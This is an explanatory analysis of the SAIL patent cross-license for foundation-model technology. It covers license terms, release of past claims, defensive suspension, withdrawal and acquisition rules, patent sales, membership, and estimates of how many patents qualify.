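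A could instead file the video method as a new application with no priority claim. Legal 500 says such an application can fall outside the commitment once a member has withdrawn, but warns that earlier publications, including those from the applicant's own patent family, may then count against it. American patent applications normally become public after 18 months, so A's 2023 text would have appeared around September 2024. The law generally disregards an inventor's own publication only if it came out within a year before the new filing, so this exception would not help an application filed in 2031.

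A loses little by giving up the 2023 date if the video method is a real advance on the 2023 text. Claims that depend on new material get only the later filing date anyway, and a separate patent could last until 2051, while the continuation-in-part would expire in 2043. But if A wants to reword its old claims to cover a competitor's latest model, it needs the 2023 date, because otherwise A's own publication would probably defeat the new claims. Section 6.21(ii) therefore has the most effect on this kind of continuation, which is the kind competitors fear most.

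While A is still a member, putting a new patent in a separate family does not exclude it from the license, because A's ownership is enough to make it a Subject Patent.

The outcome after exit is less clear if the earlier patent was never a Licensed Patent. Suppose A leaves with a pending chip application that also describes a way to train models, and then files a continuation that claims the training method. The continuation is a Subject Patent under § 6.21. However, according to both Legal 500 and Mondaq, the exit rules cover later patents that claim priority to a Licensed Patent, and the chip application was not one. A could argue that its former fellow members have no license to the continuation.

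### What careful drafting can change

A member can also influence what it licenses by how it words its patent claims. Member A could claim its scoring method for training any model, or only for training models that read dental scans. Developers of foundation models would infringe the broad claim, so it would bring the patent under the license. The narrow claim probably would not, unless someone used the method on dental scans while training a general model.

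Recent decisions limit this tactic. In *Dental Monitoring v. Align Technology* (July 2026), the Federal Circuit applied its *Recentive* ruling on generic machine learning to a deep-learning system for analyzing images of teeth. Some of the claims required training on more than 1,000 images of dental arches. Legal 500's *AI Patent Claims* (2026) explains that the court found this insufficient because it regarded training on a particular kind of data as a normal part of machine learning. A claim that is new only in its domain may therefore fall outside SAIL's license but turn out to be invalid.

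A safer claim contains a technical improvement, such as a better way of training. But a better way of training dental models may well work for foundation models too. A could claim the improvement only for dental scans and keep the right to enforce it against other members. Anyone who used the improvement elsewhere would then not infringe, including companies outside SAIL that A could have charged. For many members the broad claim will be worth more, even though other members get a license to it.

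The improvement probably has to appear in the claim itself. In *Trustees of Columbia University v. Gen Digital*, decided in March 2026, Columbia relied on improvements in malware detection that the Federal Circuit could not find in the relevant claims. The court held that the claims were directed to an abstract idea, but sent the case back for the second step of the eligibility test. The USPTO had been more lenient in an August 2025 memo, quoted in training slides from the law firm Cooley, which said that a claim does not need to recite the improvement explicitly. The memo does not bind the courts, so an applicant who relies on it could get a vague patent past an examiner and lose it in a lawsuit.

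Cooley also points out that one company often trains a model while another uses it. Applicants have good reason to claim the two activities separately, because an American court will generally find direct infringement of a method claim only if one party carries out or controls every step. Separate claims also matter under SAIL, because a claim on a general training method is usually within the field, while a claim on using the trained model to approve loans is probably not.

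If A puts both claims in one patent, the training claim is enough to make it a Licensed Patent. This matters little while A owns the patent, because the license still doesn't permit other members to approve loans by A's method. But if A sells the patent, the buyer takes it subject to SAIL's license, whereas a separate patent on loan approval could be free of that license. A would do better to put the two inventions in separate patent families from the start because, according to Mondaq, patents issued after a member leaves become Licensed Patents if they claim priority to an existing Licensed Patent.

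## What each member grants and receives

Section 1.1 of the membership agreement contains the license and the release. Mondaq describes the license as worldwide, royalty-free, non-exclusive and irrevocable, and CMS adds that it is non-sublicensable and non-transferable. These terms are common in patent licensing, but some have unusual effects when a group of companies uses them.

### The wording of the grant

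The license's worldwide scope matters because patents are national. Suppose A has patents on document scoring in the United States, Germany and Japan. A license to only the American patent would let B train its model in Virginia but leave B open to a lawsuit if it used the same method in Munich. SAIL licenses all three patents to B.

"Royalty-free" means that B owes A nothing, no matter how much B uses the method.

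Because the license is non-exclusive, A can still license its method to companies outside SAIL. But A can no longer offer an outsider the exclusive right to use the method in foundation models, since the other members already have that right. Joining could therefore hurt a start-up that hopes to sell an exclusive license to one large developer. B gets only permission to use the method, so if an outsider copies it, B normally can't sue, and A may decide not to.

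"Non-sublicensable" means B can't pass its permission on to customers or partners, and "non-transferable" means B can't sell it. If B sold its model business to an outsider, the buyer would need its own license from A. Without these limits, an outsider could pay one member for access to every member's patents without licensing its own in return.

"Irrevocable" means that A can't take the license back just because it regrets the deal or has found someone who would pay. A member can still lose its license, for example by suing another member over a foundation model or by leaving SAIL. Section 5.8 lists the only grounds for suspending a license or ending a membership, and any attempt to do so on other grounds is void from the start. Companies that sign the *LOT Agreement* (2018) license each other any of their patents that later pass to an assertion entity. The agreement explicitly limits the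 word by calling that license "irrevocable (except as provided in Section 2 below)", and its second section deals with withdrawal and changes of ownership. SAIL's license probably works in the same way.

Mondaq reports that the agreement calls each member's grant "present, fully vested, and irrevocable". "Present" means that the member grants the license now and does not merely promise to grant one later, and "vested" means that the right already belongs to the recipients. A member can lose the licenses it receives, but because its own grant is irrevocable, its patents remain licensed after it leaves to the companies that were members at the time.

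### The release of past infringement

A license alone permits only future conduct. Suppose company B has trained its models with company A's scoring method since 2022, and both join SAIL in 2027. The license lets B continue, but without a release, A could still sue over the earlier training, all of which falls within the six-year limit on claims. Under SAIL's release, A gives up that claim.

According to Mondaq, the release can matter as much as the license to a company considering membership. It may matter more to an established developer, which can often design around a patent when it builds its next model but can't change how it trained the models it has already sold.

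The release is also a disadvantage for a company that has a claim against another member. If A has spent two years preparing a case against B over B's language models, joining SAIL would end that case. A company with a strong claim against a member would do better to settle or win the case before joining.

A member keeps any infringement claim outside the licensed field, such as one over its chip patents. The license also doesn't affect patents the member sold before joining, because someone else now holds those claims.

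How the release treats companies that join late is less clear. The closest model is the *OIN 2.0 License Agreement* of the Open Invention Network (OIN), a cross-license for Linux and other open source software that SAIL's manager names as its inspiration. That agreement sets a separate cut-off date for each newcomer, normally no earlier than the day it joins. If SAIL does the same, a developer could use members' patents without permission from 2026 to 2030, then join and owe nothing for those years. This would weaken the case for joining early, although a member could sue the developer before it joined.

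### Affiliates, resellers and customers

The license extends to members and their "qualifying affiliates", according to Legal 500. An affiliate is usually a company under the same control as the member. The *LOT Agreement* generally defines control as holding more than 50% of the voting shares or having the power to choose most of the board, and a company stops being an affiliate when that control ends. If SAIL uses a similar test, a subsidiary that a member spins off would lose its license unless it joined separately.

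Affiliates can include parent companies too. Under the *LOT Agreement*'s general definition, Genentech's membership would extend to its parent, Roche. Under OIN's contract, parents must license their own patents but receive no license through their subsidiary. The phrase "qualifying affiliates" does not make clear which approach SAIL takes, and the choice could greatly change what Genentech's membership is worth to the other members.

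Resellers and customers get the release but not the license. The agreement calls distributors and resellers "Channel Entities" (§ 6.3) and defines customers to include businesses and consumers, whether they buy from the member directly or through someone else (§ 6.6). OIN's release covers the same two groups under the same names, so SAIL's drafters may well have borrowed the arrangement. The condition that the license would now permit the conduct presumably refers to the member's own conduct, because customers have no license and would otherwise get nothing from the release.

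Customers need protection because they can infringe a patent by using a product they bought. Once a patent has passed to an assertion entity, the *LOT Agreement* gives a member's customers and resellers immunity for using and reselling the member's products. SAIL's license has no equivalent for future use. Section 1.2 also rules out additional implied rights, so a customer would struggle to argue that B's license implicitly covers B's customers.

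### When a sale uses up the patent right

A customer's best protection is often patent exhaustion, the rule that an authorized sale uses up the patent right in the item sold. If B has a license from A and sells a product that contains A's invention, the buyer can use or resell that product without A's permission. Exhaustion comes from patent law, not the contract, so § 1.2 probably does not affect it.

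The US Supreme Court applied the rule to a similar chain of companies in *Quanta v. LG* (2008). LG had licensed patents to Intel, which sold chips to the computer maker Quanta. Quanta combined the chips with other companies' parts, and LG sued. The court held that Intel's authorized sale had exhausted LG's patent rights, including those in patented methods, because the chips embodied the essential features of the inventions.

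Exhaustion applies only if the license allows the sale. If B sells an end-user application, which is outside SAIL's field, A has not authorized that sale, so the buyer can't rely on exhaustion against A's patents on the application.

Exhaustion is also uncertain when a developer offers its model over an API, because the customer never receives a copy of the model. The customer sends text to the developer's computers, which run the model and return an answer. A court could regard this as a service and hold that there was no sale to exhaust the patent rights. A downloaded model looks more like a sold item, but developers usually license copies of software instead of selling them, so a patent owner could argue that there was no sale in that case either.

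Legal 500 advises lawyers to examine both the transaction and the patent claims before they rely on exhaustion for a hosted model. An API customer may not need that defense if a claim covers only steps that B carries out on its own computers, because B's license covers those steps and the customer may not infringe.

### A bank that fine-tunes a hosted model

Suppose a bank outside SAIL pays for access to B's language model. The bank wants the model to draft replies to mortgage customers, so it uploads 20,000 old letters, and B's servers fine-tune the model on them. The bank then sends new letters through the API and receives drafts.

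A's patent on scoring training documents should not be a problem for the bank, because B used that method under its license to build the original model. Suppose A also has a patent on fine-tuning a model by training a small set of additional weights. B carries out this method too, on its own servers, and the license covers fine-tuning. The bank has a good argument that it infringes neither patent.

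The bank's position is weaker if it downloads the model and fine-tunes it on its own computers. The bank itself carries out A's method without a license, and B can't give it a sublicense. Exhaustion may not help either, since B supplied a finished model and A's patent covers something the bank did to it afterwards. The bank could also have difficulty if A's patent claimed a whole system, such as a language model connected to a customer's own database. A could argue that the bank uses the entire system even though B runs most of it.

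Suppose the bank first downloaded and fine-tuned the model in 2025, and A and B both joined SAIL in 2026. Oddly, A's release would probably cover the bank's work in 2025 but not the same work in 2027. A might be reluctant to sue another member's customer, but a company that bought the patent from A would have less reason to hold back. The license that stays with the patent would protect B but not the bank.

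The bank could join SAIL and receive its own license for fine-tuning, though the finished mortgage assistant might still fall outside the licensed field. It could also check its contract with B, as Legal 500 recommends, for an indemnity, a promise to cover a customer's losses if someone sues. Indemnities often have exceptions for modifications and integrations, so B's might exclude fine-tuning. If it does, and the bank hasn't joined SAIL, the bank would have neither a license nor an indemnity for the work it did itself.

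### Keeping the zero royalty out of other disputes

A company that licenses its patents to other members for free may find it harder to charge outsiders for them. In the United States, a patent owner who proves infringement is entitled to at least a reasonable royalty, and courts often estimate it from what other companies have paid for the same patent. If A sued an outsider for $50 million over document scoring, the outsider could point out that SAIL's members pay nothing. It could also use the license to oppose an injunction, a court order to stop infringing. Courts grant an injunction only if money would not be adequate compensation, which is harder to show for a patent that the owner already shares with competitors.

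According to Mondaq, SAIL's members accept that the royalty-free rate is not a negotiated royalty, and they promise not to present it as relevant to a reasonable royalty or an injunction in outside disputes. The *LOT Agreement* contains almost the same promise.

The clause is most useful when one member sues another outside the licensed field. If A sues B for using document scoring in a mail program, B can't cite A's free license for language models as evidence that the method is worth nothing. The clause also restricts a member defending itself against an outsider. If an assertion entity sued B over a training method, B couldn't cite SAIL's terms as evidence that such methods are usually licensed for free.

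The outsider in the $50 million case has made no such promise, and Mondaq considers the clause's effect on non-members untested. The outsider could easily find the evidence, because SAIL publishes its terms. CMS suggests that those terms and the fee are arguably setting a new benchmark for AI patent licensing, which is the conclusion the clause is meant to prevent. A's better answer is that its license to members is not really free, because each member licenses its own patents in return, and the outsider has offered nothing comparable.

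### If a member goes bankrupt

A bankrupt member's patents may be among its most valuable assets, and they would sell for more without SAIL's license attached. American bankruptcy law lets a trustee, who manages the member's property for its creditors, reject contracts under which both sides still have duties. If rejection ended the license, whoever bought the patents could sue other members for infringement.

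Section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code prevents this by letting a licensee keep its rights after the trustee rejects the contract. Mondaq reports that SAIL's members can make that choice. A licensee that keeps its rights must normally continue to pay any royalties, but SAIL has none. The licensee keeps the rights that existed just before the bankruptcy began, so B could keep using A's existing patents but probably couldn't demand a license to unrelated inventions that A patented later.

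The protection is less certain for foreign patents, because the Code defines intellectual property partly by reference to American patent law. To avoid this problem, members of the *LOT Agreement* agree that all the patents it covers count as intellectual property under the Code, but a court might not let companies widen a statute by agreement. A member that goes bankrupt in Japan or Canada would also first come under the law there.

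### No defense fund and no clearance

If an outsider sues a member, SAIL does not pay the member's lawyers or challenge the patent at the USPTO, and the license provides no indemnity if the member loses. Anthropic therefore has to deal with the University of Tennessee Research Foundation's suit without SAIL's help. A company that wants other kinds of protection can buy them separately from providers such as RPX or Unified Patents.

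The Shared AI License Foundation promised at its launch that its patent commons would give members "freedom of action" to invest in AI. But Legal 500 warns that membership does not replace a freedom-to-operate review, in which lawyers search for patents that a planned product might infringe. Membership only shortens the review, because lawyers can rule out members' patents on the model itself.

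## How a member's rights are suspended or lost, and what happens to patents that are sold

Under § 5.8, a member loses its license only if it triggers defensive suspension, withdraws, fails to pay its fees, comes under new control or breaches the warranties it gave in § 3.2. SAIL therefore can't expel a company just because the other members object to its conduct. When a member does lose its license, the others keep the right to use its patents. Mondaq considers this asymmetry the crux of the agreement.

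### Four triggers for suspension

Defensive suspension, in § 2.3, is meant mainly to deter members from attacking each other. A member's license is suspended if:

- it sues another member for patent infringement over that member's use or distribution of Covered AI Technologies;
- it challenges the validity, patentability or enforceability of another member's Licensed Patent, unless it does so in response to such a suit;
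- it materially assists someone else in an infringement suit or a challenge of this kind; or
- it falls under a US government restricted-party list, and keeping its license in force would violate American export control law.

Suspension for a suit, a challenge or an act of assistance takes effect 30 days after the other member gives written notice. The offending member can avoid it by withdrawing or settling the matter within that time. The export-control trigger has no grace period.

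Section 2.3 does not forbid members from suing each other, and a suit does not breach the agreement. Suits outside the licensed field do not affect anyone's license. For example, Microsoft could sue Meta over the optics in a headset, and both would keep their rights under SAIL.

The risk is greatest when the parties disagree about whether the license covers a technology. Suppose A sues B over a coding agent, arguing that it is an end-user application, which the license excludes. B replies that the agent is a Covered AI Technology and gives notice. A's suit does not trigger suspension if A is right, but if B is right, A will probably lose the case and will have had no license since the thirtieth day. No court is likely to settle the question within 30 days, so A must decide whether to drop the suit without knowing who is right. Continuing is a serious risk for a company that trains models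 with other members' methods, but a company that has stopped training models would lose little by being suspended.

A member can also have its rights suspended for suing over a patent that SAIL does not license. For example, A might have an exclusive license to a university's patent that lets A enforce the patent but not sublicense it. B would have no right to use that patent, so A could sue B over B's language model and win. A would still lose its license to the other members' patents.

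### Challenges, assistance and export controls

A member seldom needs to challenge a patent it can already use for free, but the patent may also cover something outside the field. Suppose A sues B for using A's patented document scoring method in a mail program. B would normally respond that the patent is invalid. According to Mondaq, however, the exception for challenges made in response to a suit applies to suits over covered technology, and a mail program is not covered. If the clause works that way, B would have to give up either its invalidity defense or its license for language models, while A's license would be safe. B might argue that a defense in court is not a "challenge", but a petition for inter partes review almost certainly is one. Terms like this can protect invalid patents, so competition authorities are often wary of them.

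The rule seems to apply only while a member owns the patent. If A sold the scoring patent to an assertion entity, B could probably ask the USPTO to cancel it without risking suspension.

Without the rule on assistance, A could pay an outsider to sue B over the outsider's patents and still keep its own license. Funding such a suit would presumably count as material assistance, but handing over documents under a court order presumably would not. A subscription to an organization such as Unified Patents is harder to classify if the organization uses the fees to challenge a SAIL member's patent.

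According to Mondaq, companies on the restricted-party lists can't join SAIL, so the export-control trigger applies to members that the government lists after they join. A listed member's license is suspended only if the license itself has also become unlawful. Mondaq advises members with large international operations to treat suspension as a real risk, because export controls on AI were changing quickly in 2026.

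### What happens during a suspension

A suspended member loses its license to the other members' patents, apparently including those of members it has not attacked. If A sued only B, it would therefore lose access to IBM's and Meta's patents too. A's own patents would remain licensed to all of them.

The export-control suspension lasts only as long as both of its conditions hold. According to Mondaq, it is unclear whether the license returns automatically when the dispute ends for the other triggers. If A dropped its suit on day 45, it might get the license back that day, or it might have to ask for it.

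Mondaq also leaves uncertain how exposed a suspended member is to lawsuits. A's models would have no license, so B's obvious response would be to countersue. But Mondaq mentions an exception for responses only in connection with patent challenges. Without a similar exception for infringement suits, B's countersuit would suspend B's license too, because A remains a licensor. The same would happen to any other member that sued over A's models. The drafters are very unlikely to have wanted this, and other wording in the agreement may prevent it, but a member should check before relying on the threat of a countersuit.

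### Leaving SAIL

A member that leaves normally loses its license to the other members' patents. The main exception is for a member that has paid fees for at least three years and withdraws voluntarily under § 2.4(a). It keeps its license to patents whose earliest priority date is before its withdrawal takes effect, even if they are granted later or are continuations filed later. (Legal 500 gives the cut-off as "on or before" the date the withdrawal takes effect.)

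This exception is generous. A company with no patents could join for three years, pay $75,000 and leave with the right to use the members' existing patents on foundation models until they expire, about 20 years later for the newest. It would have no license to patents that members applied for after it left. That would matter little at first, since new patents usually take years to issue, but it could eventually become a serious problem in a field that changes as fast as AI.

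However, the company must formally withdraw. Mondaq reports that a member terminated for nonpayment gets no exception, so one that paid for five years and then stopped could lose all its rights.

An exception also lets a member that votes against an amendment to the agreement keep the license it receives under the old terms. Otherwise, the other members could vote to narrow the license after the dissenting member had irrevocably licensed its own patents.

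Under § 2.5(b), the license that a departing member has granted continues for companies that are members when it leaves. Companies that join later get no license to the departed member's patents, according to Legal 500. Similarly, under the Open Invention Network's contract for Linux, a member that chooses to limit its participation does not license its patents to companies that join later.

This rule could make SAIL much less valuable to latecomers. Scherer's article cites a LexisNexis estimate that IBM owned about 60% of the patents that qualified for the license in April 2026. If IBM left in 2030, existing members could keep using its patents, but a company that joined in 2031 would have to negotiate with IBM separately. Mondaq's statement that the body of licensed patents "just continues to grow" is therefore true at most for existing members, and even for them patents eventually expire.

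### When someone buys a member

A member can also lose its license if it is acquired. If the buyer is not a financial investor, the buyer or one of its affiliates has six months after the deal closes to join SAIL. If neither joins, SAIL treats the acquired company and its affiliates as having withdrawn at the end of that period. The three-year exception does not apply, because this withdrawal is not voluntary.

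The rule stops a large developer from buying a tiny member to gain access to everyone's patents without licensing its own. It exempts venture capital and private equity buyers, presumably because start-ups often change hands between such investors. Mondaq's *Today's Emerging Technology Is Tomorrow's IP Battlefront* notes that some private equity firms buy patent portfolios to make money from licensing or lawsuits. But the exemption gives them little opportunity to do this, because a member they buy remains in SAIL and its patents remain licensed.

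### Two timelines for a start-up

Suppose a start-up, C, has a patent family on shrinking language models, with a priority date in 2025. C also uses B's patented method of saving memory during training. C joins SAIL on October 1, 2026, and pays the full $25,000 every October.

In this timeline, C leaves by choice:

- **October 1, 2029:** C has paid for three full years and withdraws voluntarily.
- **March 2030:** B files a patent application on a new training method. C will have no license to it.
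- **June 2030:** Another developer, D, joins SAIL. It gets no license to C's patents, and C gets none to D's.
- **2031:** C files a continuation in its 2025 family. Companies that were members when C left can use the resulting patent for foundation models.

In the other timeline, E, a competitor outside SAIL, buys C:

- **March 1, 2028:** The purchase closes, and C is still a member.
- **September 1, 2028:** Neither E nor any of its affiliates has joined, so C's membership ends. C can no longer train models with B's method unless it negotiates a license.
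- **June 2030:** D joins SAIL and gets no license to C's patents.

| | C withdraws in 2029 | E buys C in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Fees paid | $75,000 | $50,000 |
| C's license to B's memory patent | Continues | Ends on September 1, 2028 |
| C's license to inventions that members first file after C leaves | None | None |
| C's 2025 patent family, including later continuations | Licensed to companies that were members on October 1, 2029 | Licensed to companies that were members on September 1, 2028 |
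| C's unrelated inventions, first filed after C leaves | Not licensed | Not licensed |

After the sale to E, C could probably keep running the models it had already trained with B's method, because it had a license when it trained them. But if B also had a patent on a method of running models, C would need to stop using that method or get a license by September 1.

E could save C's license by joining SAIL, but it would then have to license its own patents on foundation models to every member. A company with thousands of patents would be giving up a lot to keep one start-up's license. E should also avoid transferring any patents to C during the six months, because C is still a member and any patents it acquires become Subject Patents.

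If E instead bought C in December 2029, C would have paid for more than three years but would still lose its license when SAIL treated it as having withdrawn. C might try to withdraw voluntarily before the sale. It would then leave with a license, but E's lawyers would have to check whether that license survives a change of owner.

### When a member sells a patent

Members may sell their patents, but under § 1.3 the buyer takes them subject to SAIL's license. So does any later buyer, and anyone who receives other rights in them, such as an exclusive license.

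Suppose A sells its document scoring patent to an assertion entity in 2028. The new owner can't successfully sue B for training a language model with the method. It can still sue B for using the method in a mail program, and developers outside SAIL for any use. The new owner can't escape the license by filing a continuation, because later patents that claim priority to a Licensed Patent stay under the license. These limits should lower the price A gets for the patent.

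A company that joins after the sale is less certain to have a license to the patent. If A remains in SAIL and D joins in 2030, D can argue that the scoring patent is still a Subject Patent because A owned it while A was a member. But Mondaq describes the buyer as bound by licenses and continuing obligations "already in place", and D had no license in 2028. American case law may also favor the buyer. In *Datatreasury v. Wells Fargo* (2008), the Federal Circuit accepted that a buyer takes a patent subject to existing licenses but held that the seller's promise to arbitrate did not bind the buyer. A court could treat a duty to license future members as another promise that binds only the seller.

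SAIL's license does not cover patents that a member sold before joining. A company could sell its best patents on training to an assertion entity and join SAIL a month later. The buyer could then sue SAIL's members, including the company itself unless it had negotiated a license as part of the sale.

### Which suits the agreement blocks

SAIL's agreement does not fully block any of the three kinds of patent suit discussed earlier: suits by competitors, suits over patents that competitors have sold, and suits by outsiders. The table assumes that the party being sued is a member in good standing.

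| Who sues | Does SAIL's license block the suit? |
|---|---|
| Another member, over a foundation model | Yes, if the patent is a Licensed Patent |
| Another member, over a chip or an end-user application | No |
| A competitor outside SAIL | No |
| The buyer of a patent that a member sold after joining | Yes, within the field, but uncertain for companies that joined after the sale |
| The buyer of a patent that a member sold before joining | No |
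| The buyer of a patent from a company that never joined | No |
| A university or inventor that never joined | No |

"Block" here means that the license gives the defendant a strong defense. The owner can still sue, and the defendant may have to pay lawyers to prove that its product falls within the field.

Protection against competitors depends on who has joined. Scherer named OpenAI, Alphabet, Nvidia and xAI as notable non-members in April 2026, and none of them had joined by November. If Alphabet sued Anthropic over a training method, Anthropic could not rely on SAIL, but it could countersue with its own patents without risking its license, because Alphabet is not a member. Alphabet may have much more to gain from an exchange of lawsuits than Anthropic, which has far fewer patents than most large technology companies.

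The license is most useful against buyers of members' patents, because the threat of a countersuit often doesn't deter them. Section 1.3 greatly reduces the risk from patents that members sell, but many of the patents for sale are likely to come from failed start-ups. According to Mondaq, about 90% of start-ups fail, and their patents often sell for a fraction of what it cost to obtain them. Buyers can hold these patents until the technology becomes valuable. SAIL's license stays with such a patent only if the start-up joined SAIL before selling it.

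The license does not protect members from suits by outsiders over patents that no member has owned while in SAIL. As far as is known, all six suits against OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned earlier, including the one by Many Worlds, are of this kind. SAIL's benefit so far is therefore that it may prevent future suits, and nobody can yet measure how many.

### The case for a one-way exit

The best argument for making the granted license permanent is that members need to rely on it. If A could withdraw its patents, it could wait until B had spent $2 billion on a model that uses A's method, then threaten to leave unless B paid a royalty. Mondaq adds that any member could return to enforcing its patents by leaving. One departure might prompt others, since each remaining member would have less reason to stay. A license that ended when the patent was sold would be weaker still, because A could sell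 the patent to an assertion entity without leaving SAIL.

This explains why A's patents must remain licensed, but not why A should lose its license to the other members' patents. The usual objection is that a member permanently gives up the chance to charge the others for its patents, in return for protection that may last only a few years. Legal 500 advises companies with valuable patents on the model layer to weigh the lost licensing revenue against that protection. The exchange is especially poor for a start-up like C if a competitor buys it. C's investors may be the ones who decide to sell, but C loses its license, while Microsoft and Meta keep their licenses to C's patents.

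SAIL's supporters can reply that a company should not get to use the members' new inventions after it stops contributing its own, that the three-year rule already protects most members that leave by choice, and that a buyer can keep the license by joining. These are good reasons to deny E a license for its whole business, but weaker reasons to deny C a license for products it was already selling before the purchase.

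SAIL could adopt a milder rule, like that of the Open Invention Network. When a member of that network limits its participation, it keeps a license for products and services that it made and marketed before then. If SAIL did the same after a purchase, C could continue to sell its existing models, but E could not use the members' patents in its own. SAIL would lose some of its power to make buyers join, and lawyers would have to decide when an updated model becomes a new product. Under the current rule, a start-up that expects a competitor to buy it should weigh the loss of its license against the benefits of joining.

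## Who has joined, who has not, and what each stands to gain

SAIL had nine members in April 2026 and eleven by late November. Several owners of very large AI patent portfolios, including Alphabet and Nvidia, have not joined. Members get no license from companies that stay out, so the license's value depends largely on who has joined.

### The board, the fee and the manager

| Role | Companies | Joined |
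|---|---|---|
| Board | Anthropic, Genentech, IBM, Meta, Microsoft | April 2026 |
| Board observers | eBay, TD Bank Group | April 2026 |
| Board observer | Canon | By mid-July 2026 |
| Ordinary members | Block, Figma | April 2026 |
| Role unclear | Fujitsu | By late November 2026 |

The founders shaped the original agreement, according to Mondaq. Other members seem to have some say over changes to it, because there is an exception for a member that votes against an amendment. It is unclear how large a majority an amendment needs or whether observers can vote.

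Any company can apply if it accepts the terms and isn't on a US government restricted-party list. It doesn't need to own patents or develop AI. Even a patent assertion entity would qualify, but it would have little reason to apply because it would lose the right to sue the other members over foundation models.

According to the Shared AI License Foundation, its board hired Jamster Capital to recruit members, advise on licensing, and handle governance, publicity and accounting. Eleven full fees of $25,000 would bring in $275,000 a year, and the launch statement mentions no other income. That might not cover one patent trial, which helps explain why SAIL has no defense fund.

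RPX, which John Amster co-founded before becoming head of Jamster, works on a much larger scale. In 2014 it charged each client between about $85,000 and more than $7 million a year, depending on the client's income. It had spent about $125 million on patent rights the year before, according to *RPX*, Parloff's (2014) profile of Amster for Fortune magazine. At least three of SAIL's nine original companies, IBM, Microsoft and eBay, were already paying RPX for protection.

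Amster came to this work through the trade in second-hand patents. In 2004, Amster ran the auction at which the patents of Commerce One, a bankrupt internet company, sold for $15.5 million. The winner was secretly buying them for the Open Invention Network (OIN), which SAIL is modeled on and which had not yet launched. Amster then worked for Intellectual Ventures, which buys patents and charges companies to use them, and left in 2008 to start RPX.

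Amster often told potential clients about a set of encryption patents that a broker had offered for $2.5 million in 2008, before RPX had any money. The owner, an assertion entity called PACid, went on to sue 117 defendants, who paid $20 million in settlements and $58 million to their lawyers. RPX could have prevented this by buying the patents. SAIL does not buy patents from outsiders, so it could have helped only if a member had owned them at some point.

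### From nine companies to eleven

SAIL began looking for more members almost at once. A week after the launch, Linda Biel of Jamster told Scherer that SAIL had done "a pretty thorough job" of contacting companies that might be interested, but she would not name them. In May, SAIL held a reception called "Come SAIL With Us", sponsored by the law firm Morrison Foerster, where guests could meet current members.

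Canon was the first company to join after the launch, followed by Fujitsu. As far as is known, no company has joined since, and none has left. Canon and Fujitsu are both Japanese, and neither is known mainly for developing large language models. The original nine members were all North American, although Genentech belongs to the Swiss company Roche.

Both had also committed to OIN's updated license in January 2026, as had IBM, Meta, Microsoft and TD Bank Group, according to the Open Invention Network (2026). More than half of SAIL's members were therefore already used to sharing patents in this way, and companies without that experience may be harder to recruit.

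### What the patent totals count

SAIL's published patent total has more than doubled, mostly because of Canon. It rose from more than 33,000 families at launch to more than 62,000 after Canon joined. By November, SAIL's homepage listed more than 68,000 "member-owned patents", a figure Legal 500 describes as unverified. In April, Marks & Clerk had reported more than 20,000 patents. Some of these figures count patents and others count families, so they may not be comparable.

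The larger totals can't be counts of AI patents, because Canon alone added about 29,000 families. In 2023 Fujitsu said it had the most AI-related inventions in Japan, with 970 patents from 2014 to October 2022. If that is right, Canon had fewer than 970 there. IFI CLAIMS's *Inventing AI* (2026) reports that Samsung filed the most AI patent applications of any company in 2025, with 2,162 worldwide. At that rate, Samsung would need more than 13 years to reach 29,000.

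Canon's increase is much closer to its patent output in all fields. It received 2,988 US patents in 2025, compared with IBM's 2,467, according to a ranking published by the Japanese trade agency JETRO (2026). At about that rate, Canon would receive roughly 20,000 US patents in seven years, and it presumably also patented some inventions only in Japan.

The totals don't seem to cover whole portfolios either. In July 2025 IBM alone owned more than 38,000 active patent families (IFI CLAIMS, 2025), more than SAIL claimed for all nine original members. The launch figure's 2019 cut-off probably explains the difference. If SAIL used the same cut-off for Canon and Fujitsu, the 68,000 are the members' recent patents on any subject.

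The totals also don't measure the number of Licensed Patents, because a Canon patent on a camera lens counts as much as a patent on training a language model. Canon accounts for more than 40% of SAIL's headline figure but may supply a much smaller share of the Licensed Patents.

### How IBM and Anthropic can both contribute the most

The best available estimate of what members license comes from the LexisNexis analysis that Scherer reported in April 2026. IBM supplied 60.2% of the patents likely to qualify, Microsoft 31.7% and Anthropic 0.3%. But 41.2% of Anthropic's portfolio was likely to qualify, a far larger share than for IBM, Microsoft or Meta.

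Both sets of figures can be right because they have different denominators. If company *i* owns *Nᵢ* patents and a fraction *rᵢ* of them qualify, it contributes *Nᵢrᵢ* patents. Its share of the license is that number divided by the total for all members. Anthropic has a higher *r* than IBM, but it owns so few patents and IBM so many that IBM still contributes about 200 times as many.

These percentages and IFI CLAIMS' count of 38,000 families in IBM's portfolio give a rough estimate of how many families qualify. If 4.3% of IBM's families qualify, it contributes about 1,630. Since that is 60.2% of the total, the nine original members would have had about 2,700 qualifying families. This is more than the 1,400 estimated earlier from SAIL's launch figure, which left out older patents.

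| Company | AI share of its portfolio | Share of its portfolio likely to qualify | Share of all qualifying patents | Qualifying families (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 15.4% | 4.3% | 60.2% | 1,630 |
| Microsoft | 14.0% | 3% | 31.7% | 860 |
| Meta | Not reported | 1.7% | At most 7.8% | At most 210 |
| Anthropic | About 95% | 41.2% | 0.3% | 8 |

The last column could easily be off by a few hundred for the larger companies, because LexisNexis and IFI CLAIMS may count patents differently. The numbers still seem plausible. Eight qualifying families would mean that Anthropic owned about 20 in all, which fits with IFI CLAIMS's finding that the company filed eight applications worldwide in 2025.

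Most AI patents do not qualify for the license. If all the qualifying patents are AI patents, the license includes about 28% of IBM's AI patents, 21% of Microsoft's and 43% of Anthropic's. The rest presumably cover things like applications and specialized models. Even an accurate count of members' AI patents would therefore overstate how many they share.

LexisNexis estimated which patents fall under § 6.5, but whether a patent is licensed depends on the infringement test in § 6.15. Applying that test would mean comparing thousands of claims with real models, so the estimates are best treated as approximate. Counting patents also gives a crucial patent the same weight as a useless one. IBM and Microsoft still lead on LexisNexis' index of portfolio strength, which accounts for technological impact and strategic importance.

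The estimates date from before Canon and Fujitsu joined. If 1% of Canon's 29,000 patent families qualified, they would add 290 families to the license and reduce IBM's share to about 54%. Anthropic's 41.2% would stay the same, because it depends only on Anthropic's portfolio.

### What a company gains or gives up by joining

As a rough guide, joining pays if *p* × *L* exceeds $25,000 + *R*. Here *p* is the reduction in the yearly chance of a patent suit, *L* is what such a suit would cost the company, and *R* is the yearly licensing revenue it would give up by joining. The formula leaves out the release of past claims, which favors joining, and the permanence of a member's grant, which counts against it.

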